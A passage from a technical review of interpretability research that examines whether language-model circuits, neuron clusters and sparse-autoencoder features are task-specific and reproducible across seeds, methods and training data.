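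A second test ablates fewer components at a time. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those exclusive to each. Ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most on every task except Addition. Ablating a task's exclusive components generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of its own accuracy but only 25% of the other tasks'. Most of these component circuits therefore lack specificity even when ablation doesn't push accuracy to the floor.

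Differences in circuit size could distort the gap for neurons, because ablating more neurons usually does more damage. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has 6,874 neurons, while the circuits for the other tasks average 1,234, so part of the CopyColors gap may come from size. But the ARC Challenge circuit has only 173 neurons, while the others average 2,574, and ablating it still damages ARC Challenge more than ablating the others does, which is strong evidence that the circuit is specific to that task.

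Neuron circuits are not perfectly task-specific either. In the same model, ablating a task's own circuit removes 55% to 100% of the accuracy on Addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, but ablating another task's circuit also removes 26% to 31%.

IOI is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. Boolean Logic also shows no gap in Gemma 2 2B, but the model's accuracy before ablation was only 51% on a question with two possible answers, so ablation could remove almost no above-chance accuracy.

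### Sparse features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from public SAEs, one for each of the 26 layers. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components.

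Feature circuits achieved this with about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, but they were hardly more consistent outside Addition. SAEs with four times as many features gave the same reuse on CopyColors and IOI and slightly less on Addition. The SAEs miss part of the model's activity, up to 53% of the variance in one layer, which the experiment left untouched.

The features also help explain the IOI exception. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI task circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A researcher who kept only the recurring features would therefore discard the ones that determine the answer.

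### The method can matter more than the task

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56, so switching from EAP-IG to RelP changes the circuit more than keeping EAP-IG and switching tasks. RelP circuits for different tasks overlap less than EAP-IG circuits do.

For example, on IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has 22 components, 95% of them MLP blocks, while the RelP circuit has 21, 81% of them attention heads. The two circuits can therefore share at most five components, so their Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.13.

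Neuron circuits for Addition are easier to recognise across methods than those for the other tasks. The two methods' circuits have an index between 0.32 and 0.43 for Addition, and 0.3 or less for the other tasks. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap.

Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that either is wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that share only 4.1% of their combined edges. Each still answers every test prompt correctly when all edges outside it are set to zero. The search rewarded accuracy and penalized reusing edges from an earlier circuit, so the result shows that either set of edges can do the task, but not that the model normally relies on both.

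In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without penalizing overlap. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

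Equally good alternative circuits are a less convincing explanation for the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP, because the two methods' component circuits differ so much in necessity (0.56 against 0.11). It is also unclear which method to trust. RelP agreed with exact patching far better than plain attribution patching did, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not include EAP-IG in that comparison.

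### Three explanations for the overlap between tasks

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks provide general machinery, such as stored knowledge or a useful representation of each token. Of the 17 components that belong to all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which suggests it does little task-specific work. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, including the digits in Addition and the names in IOI. It could be doing the same general job in every task, finding the relevant words.

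Their second explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each component has to carry many features. Two tasks could then use the same MLP block for unrelated purposes, and ablating the whole block would damage both. The neuron results fit this explanation because splitting the blocks into neurons makes the circuits much more specific.

The third is that reuse may be a strength. A model that applies the same operation to many tasks may generalize better than one that learns each task separately. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interprets this overlap as a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that components also overlap between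 tasks as different as Addition and ARC, so a shared component may be one that every task needs.

Ablating whole components cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would compare how two tasks use the same component. Zhang and colleagues do this by finding the main directions in the gradients of a component's weights for each task. They then measure how closely two tasks' directions match, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (one set lies within the other). In two small models, attention heads in early layers had similar directions across most of twelve tasks, but those in late layers had similar directions only within families of related tasks. General machinery may therefore explain more of the overlap in early layers than in late ones.

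### Could clusters of neurons have both properties?

Clusters could recur more consistently than single neurons if several neurons are interchangeable. Suppose a task needs any two of five similar neurons, and each example uses a different pair. Each neuron then appears in 40% of the circuits, so none enters the task circuit. But if the five form one cluster, and a cluster counts as present when any member is, the cluster appears in every circuit.

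Large clusters would pass this test too easily. If each example keeps a random 10% of neurons, a random group of 20 will have at least one member in about 88% of examples (1 − 0.9²⁰). The comparison therefore needs random clusters of the same sizes as a baseline. It also needs a measure of specificity, because a cluster containing the whole model would always recur.

The closest test so far is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on each of ten million prompts, and linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into communities.

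A community counted as explaining a new prompt if, in at least one layer, removing it changed the prediction substantially and keeping it preserved the prediction when nearly all other neurons were removed. Communities of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller run, the figure was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% after shuffling neurons between communities. Some communities are therefore real units that recur across prompts, but about 90% of prompts remain unexplained.

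One community of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts that the full community explained, 99.7% ended in "an". On 100 of these prompts, removing any one of the six neurons hardly changed the prediction, while removing all six changed it greatly. Such redundancy could make a group more consistent than its members, but not every community has it. Another community, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, depends heavily on a single neuron.

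The 99.7% figure covers only prompts on which the community was both necessary and sufficient, so it is not a full test of specificity. It leaves out prompts where removing the community would do damage but keeping only the community would not be enough. Shilov and colleagues also report that the communities depend on the data and on the setting that controls their size. Communities from the best single setting explained only 5.7% of prompts, and pooling communities from six settings raised this to 10.3%.

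Nobody appears to have measured both reuse and the specificity gap for clusters of neurons. One could measure both by first clustering neurons on half of each task's examples, perhaps with the attribution profiles that Arora and colleagues use, and measuring reuse on the other half. One would then ablate the recurring clusters on their own task and on the others, and compare them with shuffled clusters of the same sizes.

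## Clusters built from units that fire together or are wired together

Attribution methods group units by what they contribute to particular outputs. Researchers can also ignore the output and group units that are active on the same text ("fire together") or have large weights between them ("wired together"). This doesn't require choosing a task, and the resulting clusters often pass strict tests against chance. But those tests rarely check whether a second run would group the same units together.

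### Functional lobes among SAE features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for large groups of features that tend to fire in the same documents. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large, mixed text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12.

Li and colleagues took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256. A feature fires if its strength exceeds 1, and two features co-occur if both fire in the same block, even if they fire 200 tokens apart. They then converted the co-occurrence counts into an affinity, a similarity score for each pair of features, and compared five formulas for doing so.

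The choice of formula matters. Suppose that out of 200,000 blocks, feature A fires in 1,000, feature B fires in 10,000, and both fire in 900. Features C and D each fire in 1,000 blocks but never in the same one.

| Affinity | Definition | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | Blocks with both / blocks with at least one | 0.09 | 0 |
| Dice | 2 × blocks with both / (blocks with the first + blocks with the second) | 0.16 | 0 |
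| Overlap | Blocks with both / blocks with the rarer feature | 0.90 | 0 |
| Simple matching | Blocks with both or neither / all blocks | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Phi | Correlation between the two features' presence | 0.28 | −0.005 |

Simple matching rates C and D as more alike than A and B, because it counts the many blocks where neither feature fires. Jaccard and Dice give A and B low scores because B is so much more common. Phi allows for how often the features would meet by chance:

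φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁· m₀· m·₁ m·₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only one. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks with and without each feature.

Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the affinities, as ADAG does to attribution profiles. With phi as the affinity measure and two clusters, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three clusters, the English lobe mostly split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

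They then clustered the same features by the cosine similarity of their directions, without using the counts. They compared the two clusterings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much information the clusterings share (0 for chance, 1 for identical clusterings). They also trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Phi gave the best match on both tests.

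Their null hypothesis was that co-firing and direction are unrelated. To simulate it, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters in the first test and replaced the directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines.

Such figures rule out chance but do not imply a close match. With 16,000 features, shuffled labels almost never agree by more than a tiny amount, so 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06 for two clusters of equal size. Some of the agreement probably comes from the SAE itself, since features with similar directions tend to respond to the same activations.

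### What the lobes depend on

The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five affinity measures, although the rest of the map varied. It also remained when the number of clusters increased from two to three. Li and colleagues claim a match with direction only for clusters "at coarse enough scale", so these results provide little evidence about small clusters such as "Texas".

The lobes probably depend heavily on the text. A collection without code could hardly produce a code lobe. Long blocks also tend to produce groups that reflect the type of document. For example, a feature for closing brackets and one for variable names will often fire in the same block of code, even though they do different jobs. Li and colleagues report the lobes for one SAE and one collection of text, and they report no repeat with another clustering seed or a retrained SAE.

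Measuring co-firing token by token gives much smaller groups. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, use a procedure with no random step. They link two features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activation strengths across one prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9. They drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, then treat each connected group as a component.

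The main China component was identical whether the prompt asked for the country's capital or its currency. The language components from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few edges. These results are direct evidence that membership is stable, though over a narrow range of prompts. However, a component may just collect the rare features active on one word, because two features that each fire only on "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever else they represent.

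Deng and colleagues also chose the relevant components by hand. For countries and translation, they kept only the part common to all the prompts about a concept or relation, which removes any remaining variation across prompts. The results also depended on the dictionary. On translation, components built from SAE features steered the model to the intended answer in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of change, while components built from transcoder features did so in only about 27%.

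### Neurons grouped into experts

In some transformers, each MLP block is made of separate groups of neurons, called experts, and only some experts run on each input. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether ordinary models contain similar groups. They used an existing method to divide each MLP block in Google's T5 into 16 experts, based on correlations among neurons. This division doesn't change what the model computes.

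They tested the experts on 576 yes-or-no classification problems, such as telling apart two senses of a word, or a true fact and an altered one. For each problem, they took the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations best separated the two classes. The null model spreads these neurons over the experts at random. An expert counts as functional if the probability of it holding so many of them under this model is below 0.001.

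| Share of experts that count as functional | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained model pass the threshold on word senses, although only about one in a thousand should. The null model treats the problems as independent, but the same neurons do well on many of them, so a random group that contains a few of these neurons passes easily. The random groups are therefore a better baseline than the null model. The experts do modestly better than the random groups on word senses and much better on language tasks.

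Causal evidence also suggests that the neurons in an expert work together. Adding noise to the top-scoring 10% of experts in the last four layers cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of high-scoring single neurons lowered it less.

Zhang and colleagues then ranked the experts by how well they performed each function and compared the rankings at successive training checkpoints. The correlation between rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and about 75% for single neurons. Averaging over many neurons reduces noise, but this explains only part of the difference, because random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the experts.

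This is stability over time within one training run. For T5, the researchers grouped the neurons at the last checkpoint and applied that grouping to all earlier ones. The result shows that a fixed group keeps its relative strengths, but it doesn't show that the method would find the same group at an earlier checkpoint or in a model from another seed.

### Clusters in the weights

A network's weights also define a graph, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as edges. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used spectral clustering to divide such graphs into 12 clusters, mostly for small image classifiers. They scored each division by its normalized cut:

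n-cut = Σᵢ (edge weight leaving cluster i) / (total edge weight attached to the neurons in cluster i)

A lower value means better-separated clusters. For the null model, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They trained five networks per condition from different random starts. Pruning set 90% of the weights to zero in every network in this table.

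| Network and training | n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks better than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout (randomly disabling neurons in training) | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with an L1 penalty on weights instead | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional network with dropout, photographs | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

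Clusterability thus appears consistently across training seeds in some conditions and is consistently absent in others. It is also a matter of degree. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. For the digit network with dropout, that share is 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling.

Results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters resembled those with 12, but with two clusters, none of 40 networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Clusterability doesn't require meaningful categories. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks to memorize random labels for images of pure noise, and all ten became more clusterable than their shuffles, while networks that failed to learn such labels did not.

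In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They compared each cluster's units in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. For unusually many clusters, removing the units reduced accuracy more than removing random groups did. But removing the typical cluster often did no more damage than removing a random group. In one network trained on photographs, removing a weight-based cluster did about half as much damage on average as removing a random group.

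A single image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related features. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes of image. Hod and colleagues got broadly similar results when they clustered neurons by the correlation of their activations instead of by their weights.

The two methods can score similarly without finding the same clusters, although some overlap is plausible. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, found that neurons grouped by their weights also showed clear clusters of activity.

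### Clusterable networks without fixed clusters

Filan and colleagues show that a network's neurons can be divided into clusters with a low n-cut, and that this recurs when training is repeated. These results do not establish that two particular neurons belong in the same cluster, because many different divisions can have the same n-cut.

Suppose 120 neurons form a ring, and each has equal connections to the five nearest neurons on either side. If the ring is cut into three arcs of 40, only 7.5% of each arc's connections cross a boundary, for an n-cut of 0.225. Far more would cross if the connections were shuffled, so the ring is much more clusterable than chance. But the cuts can be placed in 40 different ways, all with the same n-cut. If one run shifts the cuts by 20 neurons, the adjusted Rand index between the old and new clusters is only 0.24. Retraining could therefore produce a ring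 with the same n-cut every time but different clusters.

Large networks often have this problem. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) examines it for modularity, a score that compares the connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. There are so many high-scoring divisions that an algorithm can easily find one, but the best is hard to find among them. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) proves that in sparse networks with n nodes, the number of divisions within about 1/n of the best score grows exponentially with n. The theorem covers only modularity, but the ring shows that n-cut can have ties too.

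Filan and colleagues had a related problem with large image models, where clustering was less stable, so they used 100 random starts of k-means instead of ten. More starts make a good score easier to find, but they give no basis for choosing between equally good divisions. Neither Filan and colleagues nor Hod and colleagues compare cluster membership between training runs.

### Repeated clustering in recent work

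One remedy is to cluster the units many times and record how often each pair ends up together. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) recommends this for brain networks, and *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) applies it to language models. The latter runs the Louvain algorithm, a randomized method for maximizing modularity, 100 times on a network of a model's modules, then clusters the modules again by how often each pair shared a community.

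This reduces the effect of the clustering seed, but every run uses the same network, so it can't show whether another model or dataset would give the same communities. The final clustering can also hide disagreement between runs. In the ring, neighbours share an arc in 39 of the 40 possible divisions, and neurons 20 places apart share an arc in 20 of them. The frequencies fall smoothly with distance, so there is no natural boundary, but a second clustering would still draw one. Researchers therefore need to report the frequencies as well as the final clusters.

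Another approach is independent component analysis, borrowed from brain imaging, which treats the activity of many neurons as a mixture of a few independent signals. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to find sets of neurons that are consistently active together. *FNF* (2026) reports that each family of language models has its own networks of this kind, distinctive enough to identify whether two models are related. The networks must therefore stay similar despite some differences between models in a family, but this is not evidence that independently trained models share them.

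Neurons that fire together may also have little joint effect on the output. Shilov and colleagues formed communities by linking neurons that often had high attribution scores on the same prompts. They then repeated their search on one million prompts, choosing the neurons in other ways. Communities based on activation strength alone explained 2.5% to 2.7% of test prompts, slightly fewer than shuffled communities did and about a quarter as many as attribution-based ones. The test favours attribution because it measures effects on the next token, and it covers only neurons at the last position of the prompt.

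## Sparse autoencoders retrained with another seed or on other data

Unlike rewording a prompt, retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces every feature in its dictionary. A supernode built from the old features may have no counterpart among the new ones. The published share of features that recur after retraining ranges from about 9% to 93%, depending on the dictionary size, the type of SAE and the training method.

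### Two ways to make a dictionary sparse

An SAE turns an activation vector x into feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Training starts from random weights and changes them to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Reducing this error alone would not keep most strengths at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to keep them at zero, two of which matter most here.

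The older way is an L1 penalty. The function σ is then ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The penalty pushes weak strengths to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones. If x is exactly twice one feature's direction, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the feature's strength comes out as 1.8 instead of 2. (Directions must keep a length of one, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction.)

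A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activation strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of through a sparsity penalty. Because the cutoff is abrupt, a tiny change in the weights can replace the feature in kth place with another one.

With either method, the loss has many local minima, solutions that no small change in the weights can improve, so two random starts can end in different ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence they found to this, and suggest that TopK's abruptness increases it.

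### The same data and a different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia 160M. Every SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features under the rule described earlier, which requires a feature's encoder and decoder to match the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

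The cutoff of 0.7 has some basis in the data, because the similarities form two groups. Features whose encoder and decoder partners agree have an average similarity of 0.72, and those whose partners disagree average 0.33. According to an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, both researchers' group, a cutoff of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features whose partners disagree. The post reports 53% rather than 42% for what seems to be the same comparison. The paper doesn't explain the change, so it is safer to treat 42% as approximate.

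Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no counterpart. Some features must therefore recur in most runs and others in almost none. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero. Training a few more SAEs and pooling their features would therefore still leave many that appear only once.

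On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. Model and dictionary both grew in this comparison, so it can't separate their effects. But Paulo and Belrose also varied the settings one at a time on Pythia:

- More features in the dictionary meant less overlap.
- More active features per token (a larger k) also meant less overlap.
- Longer training meant more overlap.

In large dictionaries, many features have no counterpart even under a looser definition. The EleutherAI post reports that this was true of more than 30% of the 131,000 features in a Pythia SAE, when a feature counted as having a counterpart if its encoder and decoder were matched to the same feature, however dissimilar the two features were.

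### More stable dictionaries with an L1 penalty

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even when they controlled for sparsity. This agrees with *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which found that L1 SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with two different seeds had similar features.

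Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in such earlier work at more than 90% and suggest that smaller dictionaries were part of the reason. For Braun and colleagues, the L1 penalty is the most likely explanation. Dictionary size probably doesn't explain their result, because their dictionary began with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 stayed active in the SAE they compared. Their use of the residual stream doesn't explain it either, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap there than in MLP blocks on GPT-2. Braun and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, nearest-neighbour matching, but this makes little difference.

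What the SAE has to reproduce can matter as much as its penalty. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which don't try to rebuild the activation vector. The researchers put the SAE's output back into GPT-2 and trained the SAE to keep the model's final predictions the same:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here y is the model's normal prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place, KL measures how much the two differ, and φ sets the strength of the penalty. For about the same damage to GPT-2's predictions, these SAEs needed 27.5 active features per token, while ordinary SAEs needed 69.4. But their features differed quite a bit from one seed to the next.

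Apparently, many different sets of features can produce the same predictions by affecting the later layers differently. When Braun and colleagues also required the later layers' activations to stay close to normal, the features became similar across seeds again, and the SAE still used only 36.8 features per token on average. So the instability came from a training goal that constrained the features too little, and a stricter goal removed it with a modest tradeoff.

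### Clear explanations for features that do not recur

A feature that appears in only one run could be noise. To check, Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. The model then had to use the explanation to tell 100 texts that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well.

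For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because it was striking, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a feature with a clear meaning.

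However, a good explanation of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) warn that high average explanation scores do not guarantee such use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of the SAEs trained on the random version could still score highly, but the fraction of features that recurred across seeds collapsed.

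### A dictionary of fifteen reasoning steps

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used very small SAEs to sort the steps of a model's written reasoning. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 features, of which three could be active per sentence. Each feature stands for one kind of step, so the SAE works much like a clustering algorithm.

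In a later version of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues trained one of these SAEs, with 15 features, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using five seeds, then compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886. Each pair shared between 12 and 15 features. The final losses were all between 0.693 and 0.695, so even the two runs that disagreed on three features described the data about equally well.

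A remark in the paper's appendix makes the 93.3% harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues wanted to use the similarity between directions within one dictionary to check that its categories were distinct, but gave up because the values were "near 1.0" for all their SAEs. If that holds for the SAE in the stability test, almost any pair of features would pass the 0.7 cutoff. The similarity between unmatched features would show whether this is the case, but the table gives only the matched pairs.

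There is still good reason to expect small dictionaries to be more stable. With 15 features, each must account for a large part of the variation in the data, and leaving out an important one raises the loss considerably. In a dictionary of 131,000, many features are useful on only a few tokens. Replacing one of these with another hardly changes the loss, so the random initialization can determine which one the SAE learns.

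Fifteen features can separate broad kinds of reasoning step, but they are too few to represent Texas and Ohio separately. Stability also doesn't show that 15 is the right number. An SAE with too few features could merge the same two kinds of step in every run, as in von Luxburg's example of three clumps and two clusters. Venhoff and colleagues chose the number by using a language model to score dictionaries of different sizes, and sizes from 10 to 20 did reasonably well.

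### Training on other text

An SAE learns from the activations that its training text produces, so the choice of text can affect both which features it learns and how well they recur. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features partly because the training text falls outside the distribution the model learned. They therefore had each model generate the SAE training text from only the token that marks the start of a document. They then trained two TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds and counted the features whose directions matched with a similarity of at least 0.7.

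The first comparison set autoencoders trained on the model's own text against ones trained on three collections of instructions and answers. The Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, so the instruction data is unfamiliar to them. In Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features recurred across seeds with the model's own text, and 13% to 22% with the instruction data. In Pythia 1.4B, the figure was 71.5% with the model's own text, but 71.3% and 71.4% with two of the three instruction collections. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points are not meaningful.

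Ordinary web text did at least as well as the models' own text in nearly every case. The table shows the share of features that recurred and the learning rate, which sets how far the SAE's weights move at each training step.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 0.0002 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 0.0002 |
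| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.00006 |

Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what the models know, but that their generated text is too narrow. For instance, the first tokens of the Gemma texts covered only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary.

The differences between rows are much larger than those between columns. They may be due to learning rate rather than model size, because Cho and colleagues used lower rates for the larger models. Every model with a rate of 0.0002 or more had an overlap of at least 38%, and every model with a lower rate stayed below 30%. The two Pythia models fit this pattern too. An SAE that takes smaller steps over about the same amount of text probably stays closer to its random start, which would make two seeds look different. Paulo and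 Belrose's finding that longer training increases overlap supports this explanation. So does the 30% overlap they found for Llama 3 8B, which is about three times Cho and colleagues' figure despite a dictionary eight times as large.

These experiments all compare two SAEs trained on the same text. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, compares GPT-2 small SAEs trained on four different text collections. It matches each feature in one SAE to its nearest neighbour in another. One collection, TinyStories, contains simple, machine-written children's stories. The other three are large and mostly taken from the web.

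| What differed between the SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed, with 12,288 features | 55–56% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Number of active features (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Text: The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| Text: RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Some of this disagreement is expected. Children's stories contain no court citations, so training an SAE on them would not teach it a feature for citations, even if GPT-2 has one. But SAEs trained on The Pile shared only 29% of their features with SAEs trained on RedPajama, even though both datasets are broad. That is about half the overlap between SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. Public SAEs from different sources are therefore likely to agree less than a comparison of seeds suggests.

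### Wider and narrower dictionaries

If SAEs found a model's true features, a larger dictionary might keep all the features of a smaller one and add new ones. The forum post's results partly fit this. Of the features in a dictionary of 3,072 trained on OpenWebText, 89% had a match in a dictionary of 12,288. Of the larger dictionary's features, 26% had a match in the smaller one, which is about as high as it could be when the larger dictionary has four times as many features.

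Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. To test what the added features do, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. A feature that lowers the smaller SAE's error carries information that SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there. A cosine similarity of 0.7 to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE roughly separated the two cases.

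Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below that similarity threshold and counted as new. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest match in the 768-feature SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also did much worse on text where this feature was active, so it was missing the information altogether. The other 879 features resemble features of the smaller SAE, which has only 768, so some of them must share a counterpart.

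Often this happens because a broad feature splits into narrower ones. But Leask and colleagues also found features in larger SAEs that combine several features from a smaller one. They explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one per colour and one per shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one per combination, and needs only one to represent the same square.

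The L1 penalty favors the second solution. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. The penalty is then 2λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. TopK SAEs also favor the combined feature, because it uses one of the k places instead of two.

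This could also help explain why larger dictionaries depend more on the seed. An SAE with room for seven features could learn the six basic ones and one combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, the data provide no reason to learn one over another, so the seed determines which one the SAE learns.

To test whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. The decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it suggests that many features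 are not basic units.

The number of features in a functional cluster, or supernode, therefore has little meaning by itself. One dictionary may represent Einstein with a single feature and another with four, even if both describe the same activity. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and recommend trying several for each task.

### Should researchers require consistency?

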